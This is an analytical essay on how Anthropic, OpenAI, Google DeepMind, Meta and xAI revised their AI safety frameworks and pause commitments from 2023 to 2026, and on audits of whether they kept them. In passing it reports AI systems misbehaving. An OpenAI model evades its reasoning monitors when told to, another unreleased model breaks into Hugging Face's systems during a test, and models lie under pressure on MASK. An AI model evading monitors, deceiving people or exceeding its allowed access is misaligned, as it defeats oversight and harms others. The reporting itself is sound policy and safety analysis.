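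Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required matching safeguards to be ready if a model reached a dangerous capability. If they were not, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the commitment as quoted by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who was replying to a critic's complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger said the conditions were very clear.

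Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the pause commitment but changed many of the rules around it. Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because quarterly deadlines had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over good ones. It replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far from dangerous, because fixed tests went out of date. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now triggered only further testing, instead of the stricter safeguards required under version 1.0. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI research.

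In October 2024, a footnote to the rules on policy changes considerably widened Anthropic's emergency exception. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, which in 2023 had required something like a rogue state.

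Anthropic revised its framework twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, of 14 May, changed one footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning capable employees who might steal the weights. Previously, the only insiders it didn't have to stop were those working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that ASL-3 was mainly about many unskilled people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier, rather than eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the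 first model it released under ASL-3.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0. For each dangerous capability, it instead listed the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals and, separately, those the whole industry ought to take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

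The two lists differ most for AI that can dramatically speed up research. For such AI, the industry list calls for security that would keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, internal controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own list consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than its paid outside testers do, and published findings. This work is useful, but Anthropic could do all of it and still release a model that fell short of the industry list.

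Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also took on new duties to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover its released models and any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because what rivals are doing is dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, must both approve.

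In an appendix, Anthropic makes two promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a model above the research threshold, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every rival that will soon have such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet do so. Neither promise covers a careless rival close behind, the situation in the race models. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic had to hold back unless it could point to a reckless rival. Since February 2026 it has been free to proceed unless it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

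Anthropic justified these changes by arguing that developers face a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on all of them. If one company paused while the others continued, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

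The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of Anthropic's argument against pausing, since in the model one careful team among five hardly reduces the chance of disaster. But one careful team out of two reduces it noticeably, and the team's care doesn't raise the risk in either case. To conclude that a pause does harm, Anthropic must also assume that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which is not part of the model. That may be true, but every company in a race has a motive to believe it about itself.

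### The four revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. In version 3.1, it stated that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require a pause. A right to pause is much weaker than a duty, but Anthropic used that right in November 2026, when it temporarily stopped general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to order an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

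Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon by raising the level of capability a model must have and lowering how destructive the weapon must be. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, it must be able to replace one of the few hundred experts in the world who could do the work, but the weapon need only be as destructive as COVID-19.

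### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. It graded models low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. After adding safeguards, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still rated high or continue developing one that still rated critical. The framework made no allowance for what competitors did.

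OpenAI published a shorter version on 15 April 2025. It kept only the high and critical capability levels, stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and began tracking AI self-improvement. It required safeguards before deployment for high capability and during development for critical capability.

It also added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area on four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The justification resembles the one in Anthropic's footnote six months earlier, that one company's safeguards achieve less once another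 developer has raised the danger for everyone.

OpenAI decides whether it has met the first two conditions, and companies seldom know much about each other's internal safeguards. The fourth condition is more substantial. If two companies adopt the same clause, each can relax its safeguards in response to the other only if it remains the more protective of the two, so they cannot lower each other's standards step by step. Both can still lower their standards to just above those of a third company that has no rules. On this point, OpenAI's 2025 text is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 text, because OpenAI must show that a rival has been careless before it relaxes any safeguards.

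### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind said it might pause deployment or further development if a model came close to a dangerous capability and no adequate safeguard was available, but it did not promise to. In February 2025 the company added rules for models that might deceive their overseers. It also said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them, arguing that these safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry uses them. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use.

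In a framework published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. A model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a biological attack, so Meta's model would not qualify if a competitor's already offered the same help. Because the thresholds already include this comparison with rivals, Meta does not need a separate competitor clause.

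Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models. The August version required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check these numerical limits more easily than anything in the other four frameworks, although the MASK limit is lenient.

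### The revisions side by side

The table codes a revision as tighter if it requires a company to do something the old text did not require, or to do it sooner, and as looser if it removes or delays a requirement. The coding is based only on duties, not on a company's aims or reasons. Where it matters, the table separates stopping rules, which can delay a training run or a release, from disclosure rules, which govern what the company tells others. The last column gives an event that came shortly before the revision but did not necessarily cause it. "None cited" means that the company's changelog mentions no rival or law.

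| Revision | Provision | Tighter or looser | Company's reason | Rival's move or legal change before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Halves the frequency of testing; allows lower safeguards if a rival is reckless; adds AI research threshold | Mixed | Quarterly tests crowded out better ones | California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Makes some safeguards depend on rivals; adds rules on deceptive models | Mixed | Some safeguards work only if all adopt them | President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, and China's DeepSeek released a strong open model, in January |
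| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds above ASL-3; drops duty to define the next level's tests early | Mixed | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | Google DeepMind's condition on rivals |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Adds competitor clause; drops persuasion; tracks self-improving AI | Looser on stopping | A rival's unsafe release weakens the effect of OpenAI's own safeguards | Google DeepMind's condition on rivals |
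| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | OpenAI's competitor clause |
| xAI, August 2025 | Sets numerical limits for models | Tighter | Completes the February draft | xAI signed the safety chapter of an EU code in July |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds manipulation threshold; reviews some internal use | Tighter | Research had identified further risks | EU duties on general-purpose AI began in August |
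| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and Roadmap | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure | A lone pause may not help; thresholds are unclear; government has not acted | California's law on frontier AI took effect in January |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Defines the research threshold by AI progress; states freedom to pause | Slightly looser | Readers found the wording unclear | None cited |
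| Anthropic 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust order outside reviews and approve reviewers | Tighter on disclosure | None given | None cited |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed | Tracks the threat better | None cited |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows research threshold; shows full reports to fewer staff; must disclose redactions | Looser on stopping, mixed on disclosure | Threshold proved hard to define; some facts are too sensitive to share widely | None cited |

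The last column is the least informative, because rivals and legislatures did something notable nearly every month in these years and almost any revision would have followed one of those events. The third column shows more of a pattern, at least at Anthropic. The company tightened its disclosure commitments and added thresholds for capabilities its models did not yet have. The clauses it loosened were mostly ones that could soon have delayed it.

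### A hard case

Version 3.4 is difficult to classify because it moved a threshold that Anthropic's models had nearly reached. Version 3.0 had set the research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate of AI progress, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's example, given in a footnote, is an ordinary year that brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years' worth of gains, or about 81-fold (9 × 9).

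In July, version 3.4 changed what the pace of progress is measured against. To cross the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate without AI and the fastest sustained rate on record without it. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened, but this does not cross the threshold because progress is no faster than before. The earlier wording could be read to include this case, so the coding rule counts the change as a loosening.

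The timing of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is awkward for Anthropic, because a company that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold would move it when its models were close. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed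 the threshold.

Anthropic's actions count against this suspicion. On 10 November, four months after the July change, it declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, as the policy allowed. It had also explained the July change in detail and kept the stated aim of catching the point at which AI begins to improve itself at a dramatically increasing rate.

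But by then the declaration required little of Anthropic. Under version 3.4, the company must carry out the research, logging, tests and outside review on its own list, but it need not halt unless one of its promises about competitors applies. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates the growth of AI systems. Any model that crossed it would have needed safeguards that Anthropic later said it might find impossible to put in place alone, and Anthropic had promised to stop without them. (Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, had not crossed the line by itself.) The redefinition in July is therefore weak evidence of racing. The decision in February to remove the old consequences of crossing the line is much stronger evidence.

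### Racing or learning

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework looks like policy learning because the company had evidence for the change, kept the same aim and took on some new burdens. Anthropic reviewed its first year and admitted small failures, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The new version gave the company a longer deadline for tests, which could be read as self-serving, but it also added a threshold and two kinds of internal report, and it kept the promise to pause.

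Real evidence also supports some of the changes in Version 3.0, but not all of them. Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop relying on sharp thresholds, but it doesn't justify dropping the pause, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has as much reason to wait as to proceed. Anthropic itself justified dropping the pause with the argument about rivals, which is the market-failure mechanism.

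Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards after finding that it could run them at reasonable cost. This is weak evidence of whether the company was learning or racing, since it could have kept them either because they worked or because they were cheap. Its decision to replace the pause with disclosure is stronger evidence, because a company that was learning and still wanted to prevent the release of a dangerous model would probably have looked for a better way to stop one. Anthropic does seem to take the new goals seriously. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports that by 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, it had built an automated system to find more weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters than its paid outside testers had found, though the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

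The first prediction also requires companies to cut a promise when it is about to bind. Version 2.2 closely matches that timing. So does version 3.0, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the first of its two research thresholds. However, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls early discussion of something like version 3.0, widely accessible to staff, as far back as January 2025. Anthropic had therefore been preparing the retreat for more than a year, which suggests that it foresaw the burden of keeping its promises well before any particular model made the change urgent.

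That date is stronger evidence against the second prediction, that companies loosen their frameworks after a rival does. By January 2025 Anthropic had made its framework conditional on what rivals did, and neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI had yet done so. When Anthropic went further in 2026, it was arguably in the lead, in Mowshowitz's view. It cited competitors, as predicted, but conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So no rival's retreat prompted this one, and a company at or near the front retreated before it had to. This is weaker evidence against the race model than against the prediction drawn from it, because teams in the model choose how careful to be by guessing what the others will do, without waiting to see.

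Another possible explanation is legal risk. California's statute requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the risk of being sued gives them a reason to promise less. That risk probably explains little of version 3.0, because Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, denies that the promise was ever as firm as people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks binding commitments were a mistake because nobody knew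 enough in 2023 to choose them well.

Karnofsky is largely right about the wording, because the footnote had been public since October 2024. But the footnote covered the case where a rival carelessly crossed a threshold first, while Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first. Anthropic also kept advertising the older promise. It opened the March and May versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By then, if Thomas remembers correctly, staff had been able to read about a possible replacement for months.

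The critics rely mostly on what Anthropic's employees told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls being told to hold Anthropic accountable to the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy, says Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepts part of this. He writes that the text of version 1.0 and statements by many employees, including himself, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism. He disputes the charge about voluntary commitments, saying the voluntary policies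 were meant to become a model for law.

Few of these people think Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. Habryka says the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he wants the company to stop scaling for other reasons. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic retreat openly than quietly. They object that a company that withdraws a promise when it becomes hard to keep should lose the trust the promise earned, and that Anthropic's new promises are only statements of intent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denies that the company has made a U-turn.

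GovAI takes a position between the two sides. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice, and it values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Chris Painter of METR worries that, without fixed thresholds to set off an alarm, the danger may rise so gradually that no single moment prompts anyone to act.

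The cooperation threshold described by Askell and colleagues helps explain GovAI's fear. A public promise to pause can make a rival confident enough to be careful too, and withdrawing the promise can undo that confidence, even if the company continues to behave well. In its appendix on competitors, Anthropic tries to rebuild that confidence by offering to be careful if the others are. The offer takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant rival, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack this information.

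Anthropic blamed competition, but it also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" and federal inaction on safety. A company would find this second explanation the most comfortable one to give. It doesn't favour either the market-failure or the government-failure view, because both predict it. The first holds that a company in a race cannot keep a burdensome promise alone, and the second that officials declined to set the common rule that would have let every company keep it.

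I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the premise that Anthropic simply had to accept the political climate. The heads of AI companies help create it, he argues, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has opened many of his essays by disparaging a pause. Amodei has since partly changed his position. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) nine months after Anthropic withdrew its own promise to stop. In it he still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real" and proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

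## Audits of whether companies kept their promises

A company can break its safety promises without rewriting them, so several groups of researchers have scored companies' actions against their promises. Nearly all of these audits rely on documents the companies chose to publish, and most of the promises they cover were easy to keep. Harder tests came in 2025 and 2026, when models reached danger levels at which a safety framework required expensive safeguards or a halt.

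### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple did in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies complied.

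In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine from public evidence whether the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own published documents supported it. Leaks and press reports did not count. Companies scored zero where evidence was missing, although they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

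The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the answers, and the whole team then settled the rest. That is less agreement than it sounds, because about half the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time.

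All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The security of model weights scored worst, with 11 companies on zero. (The paper gives the average for weight security as both 17 and 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure can be right, because just five companies scored above zero and none satisfied more than two of the three indicators.) The market-failure lens predicts this order, because strangers would bear much of the harm if a criminal stole a dangerous model. But many of the zeros may not reflect neglect, because describing defences in detail helps thieves and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all.

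Other scores were too generous. The promise to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them scored highest, at 92 per cent, partly because companies that had no such products received the points automatically. The scorers also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

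The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. If so, the promises may have attracted companies that were already careful without changing how any company behaved. Nobody scored the 16 companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed, so it is unclear how much of the 53 per cent average reflects work that companies would have done anyway.

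### The Seoul commitments

The promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. The twenty companies that eventually signed agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

Only four companies had published a framework when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other eight included the Chinese companies MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026.

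The rise from four to 12 is better evidence that a promise can change conduct than anything in the White House audit, because it compares the same industry before and after. It is still imperfect evidence, because the European Union and California were writing such frameworks into law during the same months, and companies may have been preparing for those laws.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them had helped to devise the standard they applied. They graded only the wording, so a company could raise its score by writing down a practice that it then ignored.

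A company that matched the best of the 12 on every measure would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would have scored 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk measurement, because the science of measuring risk is immature but companies could copy governance practices from banks and airlines. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Such an executive costs little to employ but could delay a launch, which may be why so few companies promised to have one.

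Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Promises worded this way are almost impossible to break, so an auditor can hardly show that a company kept them.

### Two indices and their trends

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the broadest set of grades about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index had 37 indicators in six areas. Readers can compare it with the winter 2025 edition with some confidence, because 35 of the indicators were carried over and the panel was largely the same.

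| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

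OpenAI's drop is tiny, since it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Asianet Newsable reported similar grades for the leaders in an earlier edition: a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind. xAI fell further, but it also failed for the first time to return the institute's questionnaire, and returning it is one of the indicators.

All nine companies did better at sharing information than at existential safety, the Future of Life Institute's name for preparing against extreme risks from future systems. This again fits the market-failure lens, but the gap arises partly because reviewers can read a published policy but cannot see how much a company spends on protecting its model weights. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Companies also earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a public call to prohibit superintelligence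 until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures their political positions more than their conduct.

Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ between the two editions, although it withdrew its promise to pause in that time. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, and it urges Anthropic to restore its own. It still gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade of the nine companies in that category. An average grade can hide such a change because a company can remove the one clause that might have stopped a model and make up for it with disclosure.

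The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose about subjects such as training data and computing power. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 six months later, on the same 100 indicators. The average then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

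Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that, for the latest scores, the team added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* called the drop in scores a collapse, but only the earlier rise from 37 to 58 is a fair comparison. Even then, the number of companies grew from ten to 14. The ranking is also a weak measure of safety. IBM came first in 2025, although its models are not among those that have raised the most alarm.

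A public index may soon mislead in another way. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure. A company that tells a government testing institute more and the public less will score lower on the index, even if its models become safer as a result.

### Late and missing safety reports

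In the White House commitments, companies also promised to publish a safety report with each significant new model. Three releases in 2025 came without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling that first release experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said the model needed no report because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

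Google and OpenAI both relied on the scope of the promise, which covered only significant releases and let each company decide which releases were significant. A late report harms outside scrutiny more than safety if the company has already run its tests, but if it has not, the model may be dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which is true until the report appears, and by then the public has been using the model for weeks.

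### The first thresholds, in biology

Anthropic's policy required its stronger ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it released the model on 22 May 2025 with those safeguards in place.

Anthropic kept its promise as revised eight days earlier, when it changed its security rules. Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it could have met the older version.

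OpenAI approached a similar threshold a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology if it offers novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, and requires strong security and safeguards against misuse for such a model. OpenAI described its preparations in June 2025. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, with the High safeguards switched on. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached the threshold.

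These two cases count somewhat against the market-failure prediction. Both companies adopted safeguards against a rare disaster before the evidence required them. But the safeguards were ready when the models were, so neither company had to choose between keeping its promise and launching on time.

It is also hard to say how good the safeguards had to be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the 2025 text better than the old one but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state a level of assurance.

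### A dispute over what a promise meant

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case a model acts against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

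The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, with no condition attached. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI's has some basis because the safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it.

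The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, after it had decided what to do. A company can loosen a promise this way without changing its wording, so comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change. The stakes were also higher than in 2025, because California's law now lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

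### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's framework gives its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this rating, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and in 2025 it had specified none.

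On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still on hold, along with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

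OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards the company now required at that level. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating in August and that the work it allowed already met the new controls. But it was writing the Critical standard during the same weeks when it had to meet it, and its own leadership decided when the safeguards were good enough.

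Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up its refusals. The framework sets no threshold for judging whether 91.5 per cent is a pass or a fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers instruct it to, although it respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did.

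An outside test later supported the rating itself. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. So OpenAI did not understate the danger to escape its own rules, as a company under competitive pressure might. But the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results cannot show whether those safeguards were sufficient, which was the framework's condition for release.

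Of these episodes, Astra comes closest to contradicting the prediction that companies loosen their promises when those promises start to constrain them. OpenAI reached its own threshold before its safeguards were ready, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release under the framework's existing wording. But the framework was not the only cause. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI linked a two-week pause in training to that breach, and a company with no framework might also have paused after such an embarrassment.

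OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework while the rule was still in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it said it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and it presented the revision as part of a general tightening of its standards. The duty to halt, which had just delayed OpenAI for the first time, is the clause to watch.

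## Costly restraint by companies in 2026

OpenAI's delay over Astra counts against the fourth prediction about companies, that costly restraint will be rare and short. Also in 2026, Anthropic twice held back models it could have sold and once postponed a training run, and the Chinese developer Moonshot weakened a model's hacking abilities before releasing it. How strongly these decisions count against the market-failure lens depends on how much advantage each company gave up to its rivals and what it got in return.

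### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Only organisations selected for a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to secure their own software. On 9 June the company put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

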